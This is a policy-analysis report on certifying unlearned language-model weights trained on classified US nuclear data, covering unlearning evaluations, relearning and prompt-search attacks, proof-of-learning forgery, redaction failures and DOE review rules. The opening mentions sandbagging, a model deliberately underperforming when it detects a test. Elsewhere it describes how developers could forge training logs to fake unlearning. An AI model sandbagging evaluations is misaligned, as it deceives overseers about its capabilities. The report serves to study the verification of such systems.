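Unlearning trains a model to do badly on a particular kind of question, so a low score on similar questions may show only that the training worked. The model may do much better when the questions look different. A capable enough model might also recognize that it is being tested and answer below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

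Sometimes the model discloses the information but the scoring misses it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports cases in which standard scores fell almost to zero, suggesting complete success, while the model still gave the sensitive content in other words. Most automatic scores compare wording. A classified review would need judges who understood the answers, either cleared experts or another model on the classified network.

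Trying harder to extract a fact creates the opposite problem, because a strong attack can supply the knowledge it claims to find. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined the prompt search that Łucki and colleagues had used on RMU. The search produced a 100-token opening text that raised the model's score on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a text can carry

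100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Giving the right choice out of four on 55 per cent of the questions takes, by their estimate,

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

so the opening text had room for the answers. To show that this was more than a theoretical worry, the team trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had overfitted, and used that copy to find an opening text. When they put the text in front of the same questions for the original Llama model, its score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

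This weakens the attack on RMU as evidence but does not refute it. Łucki and colleagues tuned their text on only a handful of questions, so any information about the other answers had to come from a model. The search used both the unlearned model and the original, and the attack found knowledge left in the unlearned model only if the information came from there. Retraining on harmless text avoids that doubt because it revived the knowledge RMU was meant to remove without using the original model.

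If a model produces a passage in response to a prompt, a short prompt is better evidence than a long one that the model memorized the passage. Feng and colleagues recommend the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of a passage by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If 10 tokens are enough to produce a 50-token passage, the ratio is 5, and most of the passage must have come from the weights. The ratio works badly for single numbers, because one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits and a four-digit number needs only about 13. A tester who searches for a prompt that produces a classified figure may therefore find one that encodes the figure, even if the model never learned it.

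Benchmarks have similar flaws. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave away answers. On such a benchmark, a relearning test could appear to recover knowledge that the model never had.

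The format of the questions can also reverse the result. The prompt search almost restored the original model's accuracy when the model only had to pick the letter of an answer, but it helped little when the researchers scored the text of the answers. The eight researchers, three of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommended that tests add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will really use the model, but they did not propose a pass mark.

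### Testing the tests

A test for knowledge can be checked on models whose training data is known. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small models on a set of invented facts and 30 on similar text without those facts, then checked whether 12 common measures could distinguish the two groups. ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, scored 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one model from each group, it would rank them in the wrong order about one time in five. That error rate is tolerable for comparing algorithms but a poor basis for permanently releasing a model's weights.

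Gulati and Wunder found that a common audit for forgetting can fail a model that was never fine-tuned on the deleted documents. The audit compares the model's loss on the deleted documents with its loss on unseen ones, and a score near 0.5 is taken as a sign of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 documents, then retrained them without 200 of those documents, so the retrained models should have scored close to 0.5. They did on a collection of scientific papers, but on a collection of books they scored 0.122 and 0.257, which would have counted as failing.

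The unseen books were the likely cause. They came from a different group than the deleted books and were probably harder or easier for the original model to predict, for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused books from the same group as the deleted ones, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

Weapons reports differ from public documents in subject and style, so a laboratory that tested a model by comparing the two would probably mistake those differences for evidence that the model was trained on the reports. For a valid comparison, it would need reports from the same archive that were not used in training. The laboratory should set some classified reports aside before training begins, because it cannot create this control group after training the model on the whole archive.

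Gulati and Wunder then tested three approximate unlearning methods on the papers, where their audit had worked. To pass, a method had to bring the audit score close to 0.5, move the model's loss on the deleted papers at least halfway toward that of the retrained model, and leave the rest of the model largely undamaged. No setting they tried passed. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the thresholds for passing were engineering choices, so this doesn't prove that approximate methods always fail. But some badly damaged models would have passed if the audit score had been the only criterion.

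Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, asked whether a developer could give evidence that a deletion had happened. Their measure is the average, over the words of an answer, of

ln p(before unlearning) − ln p(after unlearning)

Unlearning is auditable if this gap is clearly larger for the deleted data than for the rest. None of the eleven methods tested was auditable while also forgetting well, preserving other knowledge and concealing what it had removed.

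The proposed remedy is to train the model until the average gap for deleted data reaches 6, which makes each word of the old answer about 400 times less likely. This gives a customer evidence that the company changed something. For DOE, that evidence would be almost circular, because the laboratory would be training the model to pass the audit. A large drop in one answer's probability also does not show that the model has lost the knowledge. A second stage drafts answers with the original model and discards those that reveal deleted data, so a laboratory could not release the system without releasing the original model's classified weights.

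### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal signals could, in principle, reveal knowledge that never appears in its answers. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much information about the deleted data remains in those signals. Gradient-based unlearning appeared successful on the usual tests, but a Llama model still held 0.41 bits of information about whether data had been in the forget set (the data it was meant to unlearn). That is a substantial amount, since the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit.

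NPO and especially RMU scored much better on the same audit, even though a little further training reverses RMU. RMU scrambles the signals that the audit measures, which probably inflates its score.

Before inspection could replace testing, its developers would have to show that it finds facts wherever a model stores them. They could plant facts in a model, apply unlearning, and see how many an independent team could find by inspection. If the team found all of 300 planted facts, the formula for random questions would put the rate of missed facts at no more than 1 per cent. But that limit would apply only to facts stored the same way as the planted ones. The contrast Deeb and Roger found between birthdays and dates suggests that recently planted facts may be a poor guide to the rest.

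### What weights cannot show about their history

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can determine from a model's weights that it was never trained on particular data, because different data can lead to the same weights. If they are right, a reviewer could not avoid all these questions by examining the weights to rule out training on classified data.

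Training moves the weights by the average effect of a batch of examples. If three records would move a weight by 1, 2 and 6 units, training on them together moves it by 3. Three other records that would move it by 2, 3 and 4 units produce the same change. Real batches have to match on every weight at once, which is far harder, but Thudi and colleagues show that close matches can exist. They conclude that there is "no universally verifiable unlearning property of the weights" and that only the process can support a claim of unlearning.

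This result is about where weights came from. It doesn't prove that nobody could ever show that a model lacks a fact.

Bogen and colleagues describe a model that can produce content its developers meant to exclude. CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures, can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because people had shared photographs that included him. The researchers doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, and suggest that policymakers judge whether a developer has made reasonable efforts. That standard may suit a privacy regulator, but DOE's definition has no exception for reasonable efforts.

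A filter around the model could itself be a problem, even if recipients left it in place. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter needs information about what Spiderman looks like to block him. Similarly, a filter that could recognize the correct value of a classified dimension would probably have to contain that value.

### Proof of training

Jia and colleagues introduced proof of learning, a way to make training records checkable. The developer logs the batches of data, the settings, and periodic copies of the weights. A verifier picks a step, repeats it from the logged starting point, and compares the result with the next weights in the log. The verifier usually allows a small error because computers may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently.

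Thudi and colleagues noticed that a dishonest owner, who has the whole log, could exploit this allowance by replacing a batch that contains a forbidden record with an innocent batch that has nearly the same effect. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested existing forgeries and found that they often left errors several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding, which a verifier who set a strict limit would catch.

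*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2024) showed that a developer can pass even that check by retraining the model on permitted data chosen to imitate the effect of the forbidden examples. Every step in the log is genuine, so a verifier finds no unusual error, yet the model keeps some of the information it was supposed to lose.

This is unlikely to happen by accident. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly picked data point has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery. The deception also depends on freedom to choose the batches. A reviewer could remove much of that freedom by fixing the random order of the documents before retraining starts. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known kinds of forgery, one of which relies on the developer's control over random sampling. It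 uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm a calculation without seeing the private data behind it.

DOE can visit its own laboratories and question their staff, so honest mistakes are probably a greater danger to it than deception. Even a perfect log would not show that someone had misfiled a classified report among the listed documents.

Spot checks of the log have the same limits as random questions. If a verifier repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps and 300 steps are false, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one step is false, perhaps because a single classified report got into the training data and someone hid it, the verifier will miss it 99 per cent of the time. To be sure of catching it, the verifier would have to repeat the whole run. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, that would take another 15,800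 processor-hours, which a national laboratory could manage.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle either. At two bytes per weight, one copy of that model takes 13.8 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies would need about 14 terabytes, plus the training program's extra state. If the log starts from a published model and the laboratory trains only on unclassified documents, outside experts could check the whole log.

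### Information barriers

Arms-control researchers have worked for years on the related problem of how an inspector can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead when its owner wants to hide the design. The energy spectrum of the gamma rays a warhead emits reveals details of the materials and shielding inside. An information barrier is a device that takes this sensitive measurement but shows the inspector only a limited answer, such as a red or green light.

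Komkov, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification*, designed one at Sandia around a small neural network. An ordinary detector sorts the gamma rays into 8,127 energy bins and stores the count in each. The Sandia design, called a buffered classifier, never stores those counts. As each gamma ray arrives, the device adds a fixed set of numbers for that energy to a short list of running totals, the buffer:

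aⱼ = b + w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + w_Nⱼx_N

Here aⱼ is one of the totals, xᵢ is the number of gamma rays that arrived in energy bin i, N is the number of bins, and training sets the constants w and b. A second part of the network uses the totals to classify the material as weapons-grade or not. The team trained both parts together so that the answer would be accurate and the original spectrum would be hard to reconstruct.

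The team used simulated spectra from arbitrary arrangements of material and shielding, so the work involved no weapon designs. The best version kept 1,024 totals and was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for a network given the full spectrum. When the team tried to rebuild spectra from the totals, human analysts could not identify any of the rebuilt spectra.

The design's two protections differ greatly in strength. The claim that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from the buffer rests mainly on failed attempts to do so, and Komkov and colleagues left a rigorous proof to future work. There are far fewer totals than bins, so many different spectra would produce the same totals. But real spectra follow known physical patterns, and a better method might use them to choose among the candidates. A reviewer should trust this evidence no more than a failed attempt to extract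 a fact from a language model.

The limit on the answer is much stronger. A device that can show only red or green gives the inspector at most 1 bit per measurement, however much data it holds and however skilled the inspector is. Both sides can also examine the design before any secret data is loaded into the device. They must still confirm that the device they inspected is the one in use and that it has no hidden way to leak data, which is why Komkov and colleagues describe their algorithm as one part of a larger verification system. Even so, checking a device's few outputs is much easier than searching its memory for everything it might hold.

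Anyone who receives a weights file gets all the information in it at once, rather than through a narrow channel. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could hold about 25 billion bits. Certifying a model trained on classified data means looking for secrets in the weights after the model has already been exposed to them.

A laboratory could copy the barrier's approach by building a model from unclassified data and letting classified data affect it only through a few pass-or-fail tests. Twenty test results could transmit at most 20 bits, whatever the archive contained. Because 20 bits could still encode a four-digit number, the reviewer would have to approve the tests in advance. DOE could certify this limit without searching the weights, but the limit would also apply to any useful information the model gained from the archive.

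## Redacted documents, sanitized versions and erased media as precedents

Government reviewers routinely release parts of secret documents, and security officers dispose of disks that once held secrets. These practices are the obvious precedents for declassifying weights, because both turn classified material into something anyone may handle. Redaction works because the reviewer can see which words are secret and remove only those, whereas erasing a disk removes everything, so the person doing it doesn't need to know what was on it.

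### How reviewers redact a document

To release part of a classified report, a reviewer compares it with the classification guides, removes the classified portions, checks that the remaining text does not reveal them, and changes the markings. Under section 1045.150 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a derivative classifier (a person trained to apply the guides to documents) may not remove Restricted Data from matter meant for the public. The laboratory must submit the matter to DOE, whose own reviewers remove the data. If the new version is not for public release, a derivative classifier may remove it, but only from a document that comes from the classifier's own agency and has each portion marked with its classification. An authorized person must then review the result.

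Applied to weights, this rule would put DOE in charge of unlearning. Laboratory engineers could run the algorithm, but only authorized officials may identify the Restricted Data to be removed, so those officials would presumably have to approve the forget set. The simpler procedure for internal versions would be unavailable, because nobody can mark the portions of a weights file.

The Department of Energy's *Joint DOE/DoD Topical Classification Guide for Nuclear Assembly Systems* (1997) is a Secret document that has been released in redacted form. DOE stamped the released version "REDACTED COPY", struck through the old markings, and recorded two reviews on the cover, dated November 2019 and June 2021. Where reviewers removed text, they printed "DELETED" and wrote "DOE b(3)" in the margin, citing the Freedom of Information Act exemption for information protected by another statute. They removed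 all nine chapter titles from the table of contents but left the standard subheadings and page numbers.

A reader of a redacted document can see where each deletion is, roughly how long it is, and on what legal ground DOE made it. Anyone who thinks a deletion is excessive can appeal it. The remaining text is in its original wording, so a second reviewer can compare it with the classified copy and confirm that nothing else has changed.

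Unlearning leaves no sign of where a fact used to be, and it may also change the model's other answers. The nearest equivalent to redaction is putting the classified information in a separate addendum, which the regulation recommends to maximize what the public can see. A laboratory could do something similar by freezing the weights of an unclassified model and storing everything learned from classified data in a second file. Removing that file would remove everything learned from the classified data, but it would leave the laboratory with the model it started from.

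### Restricted Data on open shelves

Redaction and review of paper records have failed on a large scale. In 1995 President Clinton's Executive Order 12958 required agencies to declassify historically valuable records at least 25 years old. *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified* (Saldarini, 2000) reported that some agencies released nuclear weapon design information in the process.

In its first report to Congress, the Department of Energy (1999) described an audit of about 948,000 pages. The audit found that other agencies had wrongly released documents, totalling about 14,890 pages, that contained Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. Many of these documents had the correct markings on their covers. There was compelling evidence in only one case that a researcher had obtained and used the classified information, which concerned the deployment of weapons in a foreign country in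 the early 1950s.

In October 1998, the U.S. Congress, in the *Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (Public Law 105-261), barred agencies from declassifying such records without a page-by-page review for nuclear information, unless they had determined that the records were highly unlikely to contain any. A year later, Public Law 106-65 extended the requirement to records that agencies had already declassified.

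DOE's reports on this special review show that the mistakes were spread unevenly. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

| Records examined | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Classified pages per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second report, December 1999 | 52 million | about 40 | 0.8 |
| Report on microfilm records | 2.59 million | 9 | 3.5 |
| Twenty-second report, August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | about 1,600 |
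| Twenty-fifth report, May 2007 | 4.03 million | 1,193 | about 300 |

The first row comes from the Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999), and the microfilm figures come from another department report. The figures for August 2006 come from Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006).

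The rate in the worst batch was about 2,000 times the rate in the best. A sample of 10,000 pages from the 52 million would have had a 99 per cent chance of containing no classified page, and would have provided no evidence about later batches. Testing a model with random questions has the same problem, since secrets may be concentrated in a few subjects that the questions rarely cover.

Improper markings explain only some of the inadvertent releases. The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) found improper markings on 307 of the 515 documents. The other 208 were released despite being properly marked.

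By August 2006 DOE had surveyed more than 200 million pages and withdrawn 6,640 of them, at a cost of $22 million, or $3,313 per withdrawn page. Burr (2006), in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, obtained these figures and noted that most of the withdrawn pages contained Formerly Restricted Data, such as old numbers and locations of weapons, rather than design information. Archivists could remove a single page while the rest of the collection stayed open, and few people had seen the page before its removal. That remedy would not exist for weights, because if someone found one classified fact in a published model, DOE would have to treat the whole file as classified, and thousands of people might already have a copy.

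These errors also matter to a laboratory that wants to retrain a model without classified data. The archive in the earlier example, with 100,000 reports of 300,000 characters each, would fill about 10 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. If an unclassified archive of that size contained mistakes at the average rate in DOE's survey, about 33 pages per million, the retraining data would include more than 300 classified pages. The true number could be much lower, because a weapons laboratory's reviewers know the subject far better than the agencies that made these mistakes. But a laboratory's archive also contains far more nuclear information that reviewers could miss.

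Under the plan that Energy Secretary Bill Richardson sent to Congress (Richardson, 2000), DOE's auditors checked both an agency's review process (training, procedures and internal checks) and the declassified records themselves. This distinction carries over well to model weights. Reviewers took a five-day course and an examination before they could search the records, and even then they could not declassify Restricted Data. To show that a set of files was highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets, an agency could use the history of the office that produced it, but the plan described extensive sampling as more reliable than titles alone.

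With weights, the situation is the reverse of that with paper, because an auditor can examine the training process thoroughly but has no dependable way to inspect the product. DOE's experience with paper is a reason for caution about relying on process alone, since auditors discovered how badly the process had failed when they read the released pages.

The requirement is still in force. In December 2025, Congress moved it to a new place in the U.S. Code under the title *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*. DOE must report newly discovered releases in every even-numbered year. The law covers historical records under automatic declassification, so it would not directly govern a new model, but it does require DOE to plan how far agencies may use automated tools to protect nuclear information. Those tools will probably include language models.

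### Text beneath black boxes

In February 2011 the British Parliament's website published a safety report on the reactors of future nuclear submarines. The head of the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator had written it in 2009, and the Ministry of Defence had released it with passages blacked out after campaigners requested it under freedom of information law. Anyone could read the blacked-out passages by copying them into another document. Google had also automatically produced a searchable version with the full text, as The Register's *Redaction FAIL* (2011) pointed out. The press took about two months to notice. RNZ's *Secret technical data on subs published online* (2011) reported the ministry's admission on April 18.

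The harm may have been small, since the document was originally classified "Restricted", the lowest British level at the time, and The Register described the hidden passages as dull. But the ministry should have anticipated the problem because, according to Channel 4 News, UK National Archives guidelines had warned since 2006 that the ways electronic formats store information were "often poorly understood". The ministry replaced the file with an image of the redacted pages, but the original stayed available on another website.

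Later that year Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Defence Signals Directorate, explained the mechanism in *An Examination of the Redaction Functionality in Adobe Acrobat Pro* (2011). A PDF is a collection of numbered objects, some holding text and others holding shapes. A black box drawn over text is one more object, and the text remains in the file. Deleting a sentence may not remove it either, because some programs add a new version of the object and keep the old one.

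The analysts then tested Adobe's redaction tool on text stored in six ways, including form fields, scanned images and files with old versions inside. They decoded the redacted files and found no trace of the sensitive sentence in any object. They concluded that a redaction method has to "remove the data not simply obscure it". The same distinction applies in unlearning, between removing knowledge from a model and suppressing it.

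Their check worked because they knew what sentence to look for and could learn from the format's published specification where text could be. There is no specification for where a neural network stores a fact. The reviewer of a model is in much the same position as the British official who looked at the black boxes on a screen. Both see what the software displays but not everything the file holds, though the official, unlike the reviewer, had a tool available that would have revealed the rest.

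The ministry's remedy has no good equivalent for weights. Turning a page into an image discards everything the reviewer couldn't see, so the reader gets exactly what the reviewer approved. Rounding a model's weights similarly discards fine detail where someone could have hidden data. But in Fan and colleagues' compression test, rounding the weights to 4 bits brought back books that unlearning had suppressed. A true equivalent would keep the weights secret and publish a list of the model's answers after reviewers had read each one.

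### Two versions of one memorandum

In December 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sent President Johnson a Top Secret memorandum on nuclear forces. Burr compared versions released in 1999 and 2006 and listed 19 pages as examples of the differences. The later reviewers removed numbers of missiles and bombers that the Pentagon had published in its annual reports in the 1960s. The 2006 version of Henry Kissinger's talking points for a 1974 meeting also omitted the American weapon numbers, which the 1999 version had included. According to the declassified minutes, Kissinger had read nearly all of them aloud.

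Pentagon reviewers justified such deletions under the executive order, not the Atomic Energy Act, so the numbers were not Restricted Data. Burr considered the deletions absurd, and in September 2006 the Pentagon restored some charts of this kind after an appeal. The case still shows that when reviewers apply different standards to the same document, anyone with both versions can read everything that either reviewer let through.

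Public sources can fill gaps in the same way. Burr worked out several deleted numbers in a 1967 State Department memorandum from the Pentagon's published reports, and the totals helped confirm them. One deleted row would have read 988 land-based missiles and 592 submarine missiles, for a total of 1,580. DOE warned in its first report to Congress that separate pieces of information can help intelligence services build a larger picture of nuclear secrets.

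A second reviewer can either reduce the risk or increase it, depending on when the review takes place. Suppose each reviewer misses a given secret 2 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers check one version before release, the chance that the secret gets out is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent

If each reviewer prepares a separate version and the government releases both, the chance is

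1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 per cent

or 100 times as high.

Both results are less favourable for weights. Two teams that test a model with the same list of questions will tend to miss the same facts, so the second review adds much less than the calculation suggests. Separate releases are also more likely, because developers usually update a model several times. A laboratory might release one version with subject A removed, and a year later another with subject B removed but A less well suppressed.

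Noise gives less protection with each release too. If a laboratory published k versions of the same classified weights, each hidden by fresh random noise of size σ, an adversary could average them and reduce the noise to

σ / √k

Averaging four versions with independent noise would halve the noise. Differential privacy at least tracks the resulting loss of protection. If a laboratory trains four models on the same records, each with an ε of 2, the four releases together have an ε of at most 8. A reviewer who judged each model separately would approve all four without noticing that the total had risen. DOE would therefore need to keep a list of every released version of a model and test new ones against it.

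### Erasing storage media

For disks, unlike weights, officials have an accepted standard for removing secrets. NIST publishes *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Special Publication 800-88), which it last revised in September 2025. The guidelines define three levels of protection:

| Level | What it does | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites or resets every storage location that a user can reach | Simple recovery with ordinary software |
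| Purge | Uses stronger physical or logical methods, such as a drive's built-in erase commands or a powerful magnet | Recovery with advanced laboratory equipment |
| Destroy | Makes recovery infeasible and ruins the medium, for example by melting or shredding it | Recovery with advanced laboratory equipment, and any reuse |

These levels do not depend on anyone understanding the data. A disk has a known number of locations, and a technician can write zeros to every one that is reachable and read them back. If x stands for the contents of the disk, overwriting gives

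x(new) = 0, whatever x(old) was

The new contents have no connection to the old, so they contain no information about any secret on the disk. This meets the mutual-information standard that Deeb and Roger set for unlearning. An unlearning algorithm, by contrast, produces

θ(new) = θ(old) + Δ

where Δ is the change it makes. The classified weights are still one of the two terms. Engineers could overwrite every weight with zero and satisfy the standard perfectly, but the file would no longer be a model. They could also write the weights of a cleanly trained model over the old ones, which would be replacement and not unlearning.

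Even on disks, overwriting can leave data behind, much as redaction can in PDFs. Solid-state drives keep spare storage that users can't reach and move data around to spread the wear, so old copies may survive in places that an ordinary overwrite misses. Purging is meant to deal with these copies. One purging method, cryptographic erase, destroys the key to an encrypted drive, which makes all its contents unreadable at once. It works only if the drive encrypted the data from the beginning, much as the removable weights of Shilov and colleagues work only if engineers reserve them before training.

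The rules for media that held classified data are stricter. NIST's guidelines do not by themselves cover national security systems. The National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization and Destruction Manual* (2020) relies on physical methods for drives. One accepted method for a magnetic hard disk is to erase it in an approved degausser, which produces a strong magnetic field, and then damage the platters. Options for solid-state drives include burning them or grinding them into particles about 2 millimetres across.

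The agency's strict rule of destroying used drives is an unhelpful precedent for anyone who wants to release an altered model. A used drive is cheap, and the agency would rather destroy it than argue about what might be left in its spare storage. A model's whole value is the information stored in its weights, so a laboratory that applied the same rule would have nothing left to release.

### Moving files off a classified system

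Security officers sometimes need to move an unclassified file off a classified computer, a procedure contractors call trusted download or assured file transfer. An authorized person checks the file for classified information, including hidden data, and copies it to removable media. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees classified work at defence contractors, favours plain text and simple image formats because a person can inspect nearly everything in such files.

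Section 1045.145 of DOE's published regulation requires a review of output from a classified computer system unless the output is a final product that has already been reviewed or a properly marked working paper. For details of the review, the section refers readers to the regulation's definitions, presumably by mistake. Output intended for public release must also go through the usual DOE review.

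A reviewer can't read a weights file like plain text. A model with 6.9 billion parameters contains 6.9 billion numbers, and a reviewer who read one every second without a break would need about 219 years and would still know nothing about what the model could reveal. Software could check that the file had the right size and format and contained no stray text or programs. These checks would catch careless mistakes, such as a classified report left in the same folder, but would not detect knowledge in the weights themselves.

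Security officers face a milder version of this problem with compiled programs, which are also hard to read. A safer practice is to inspect the source code, move it to the unclassified computer and recompile it there. A laboratory could treat a model the same way, leaving the weights behind and moving only the training code, the settings and the list of unclassified documents, all of which a person can read. Engineers on the unclassified side would then retrain the model from those materials.

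## How the Department of Energy would review a set of weights

DOE has not publicly described reviewing a trained model for declassification, so this section interprets its rules rather than describing established practice. Suppose a weapons laboratory fine-tunes an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters on an archive that includes Secret Restricted Data, applies an unlearning method, and asks DOE for permission to publish the result. Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations would govern the request, although most of its procedures are written for documents with pages, covers and lines of text.

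### Protecting the file before the review

Under section 1045.125, the laboratory must protect the file at the highest classification level and category of information it might contain until an authorized person reviews it. If the archive included one Top Secret report, the laboratory would have to treat the whole model as Top Secret. Unlearning would not lower that level before the review, because the model might still contain information from the report.

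The laboratory must also mark the file as a working paper, with a date and the highest potential classification level. For flash drives and other special formats, DOE accepts whatever markings are practicable, as long as both the person holding the item and anyone with access to its contents know that it contains Restricted Data. A label on the drive would be enough for the person holding it, but someone who only types questions to the model would probably need a banner on the screen.

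A file can remain a working paper for up to 180 days after its last change. After that, or sooner if it leaves the group that made it, a derivative classifier has to review it and mark it as final. Every training update changes the weights and restarts the 180 days, but saved checkpoints don't change. A laboratory that kept 1,000 checkpoints as proof of its training history would eventually need a classification decision for each, though one decision could presumably cover them all.

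DOE Order 452.8A, the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), adds requirements that are harder for a model to meet. DOE approved it on August 5 to replace a 2011 order. Under the new order, weapon data may be kept only on networks that restrict it to people who need to know "the specific information being accessed". A document library can meet this requirement by checking a user's permissions for each file. A model trained on the whole archive isn't divided into files with separate permissions, so the laboratory would have to limit it to people entitled to see everything in the training data, or train a separate model for each group.

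The same order tells sites to minimize multiple copies and obsolete matter. That makes sense for paper but conflicts with the advice to save checkpoints as evidence. Whenever someone modifies weapon data, the order also requires a new check of whether the data belongs in one of three specially protected categories called Sigmas. These cover ways to defeat a weapon's controls, the design of those controls, and improvised nuclear devices. Each new version of the weights would presumably need this check.

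### Output from the classified computer

Section 1045.145, on output from classified systems, would apply to both the weights file and everything the model wrote during testing. Properly marked working papers need no further review, so testers could mark thousands of answers that way, save them on the classified network, and leave most of them unread for up to 180 days. A classifier would have to review any answers kept longer. At one minute each, 30,000 answers would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks.

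The laboratory needs DOE to review the weights for public release before publishing them, even if it marks them as a working paper. Section 1045.125 sets no deadline for that review.

### Who can declassify the file

Only the Director of DOE's Office of Classification, or a DOE official authorized to act for the director, can review the file for public release. The laboratory's derivative classifiers can classify the file but can't declassify it unless DOE has given them that power.

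Classifying the weights is also easier to justify than declassifying them. A derivative classifier can classify matter based on a classification guide or a source document whose portions carry classification markings, but under section 1045.155, a decision to declassify must rest on classification guides. The definition of a source document includes one whose information someone has "generated in new form into new matter", which fairly describes training. One marked report in the archive could therefore be enough to justify marking the weights Secret.

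If an ordinary classification guide listed the failure temperature of valve 417 as Secret, an official could recognize the figure in one of the model's answers. But the guide would not explain how to show that the figure is absent from the file's 6.9 billion numbers. The official who declassifies the file must still mark it with a name or identifier, the date, and the short title of the guide that justified the decision.

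Derivative classifiers may decide only on subjects in which they have programmatic expertise. A model trained on a whole archive would span many subjects, so the laboratory would probably need a panel of weapons specialists, with machine-learning engineers to explain the tests.

Removing only some of the classified information could leave a weights file without a lawful set of markings. If an official removes the Restricted Data but National Security Information remains, section 1045.160 requires a marking on each portion, and a weights file has no portions to mark.

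### If no guide applies

A derivative classifier who can't find an applicable guide must follow section 1045.135:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Look for other guidance | The agency's Restricted Data management official | None stated |
| Determine whether existing guidance already classifies the information | Director, Office of Classification | 30 days |
| If it does not, decide whether to classify the information and report the result | Director, Office of Classification | 90 days from receiving the matter |

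Until the director decides, the laboratory must protect the file as Secret Restricted Data at a minimum.

For an unlearned model, the director's answer at 30 days might not settle whether the weights still contain sensitive information. The director could correctly find that existing guides already classify everything sensitive in the archive, and send the laboratory a list of those guides. The procedure is for deciding whether a new fact is secret, not whether a file contains facts that are already classified.

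The director could instead treat the status of unlearned weights as a new question that needs its own ruling. DOE would then have to incorporate the ruling into its guides, as appropriate. The first guide topic on model weights may well arise this way.

Ninety days might be long enough for the computing. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning 99 twin models for comparison would take about 21,000 processor-hours, or 11 days on 80 processors. Training the same number from scratch would take more than two years on those processors. Writing classified test questions, judging the answers and having a second team attack the model would probably take longer than the computing, so the laboratory would do best to submit finished test results with its request.

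Section 1045.135 sets no consequence for a missed deadline, and a lack of response never counts as approval. Section 1045.155 rules out automatic declassification of Restricted Data, even when it is mixed with other secrets due to be declassified on a set date. If nobody acts, the weights stay classified indefinitely.

Section 1045.20 may be the most useful provision for a laboratory. It lets an agency ask the director for an "equivalency", a different procedure that meets the intent of the one in the rules. An agency could propose a fixed programme of relearning attacks and comparisons with twin models instead of a line-by-line review. Because the section covers only procedures, officials would still have to determine whether the weights contain or reveal classified information, though an equivalency could change how they check.

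### Requests from the public

A journalist or a company might also request the weights under the Freedom of Information Act or through mandatory declassification review, which lets the public ask an agency to review a particular classified item. Section 1045.175 covers requests that other agencies forward to DOE, and section 1045.205 covers those for DOE's own matter. Both require a line-by-line review.

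Each line in a weights file would be a row of numbers with no classification of its own. If a reviewer withheld some rows and released the rest, the model would probably stop working, and nobody could say what information this had protected. Reviewers could go line by line through a sample of the model's answers, but that review would cover only those answers. A requester might learn more by asking for the test transcripts, which are text that DOE knows how to redact.

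Under section 1045.195, DOE would probably reject most requests for mandatory review before they reached that point. The section bars requests for matter that contains Restricted Data on weapon design or engineering but no National Security Information. This is circular for an unlearned model, because the bar applies only if the weights still contain such data, which is what the requester wants DOE to determine. DOE would presumably go by the existing markings and refuse. A model trained on both weapon designs and National Security Information would fall outside the bar, at least if it still contained some of the National Security Information. The bar also does not cover Freedom of Information Act requests.

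DOE can decline to review information that it has already reviewed within the past two years. For a paper report, this avoids pointless work. But if a laboratory replaced a model whose unlearning had worked poorly with one whose unlearning had worked much better, DOE could tell a requester that it had already reviewed the information, even though the weights were different.

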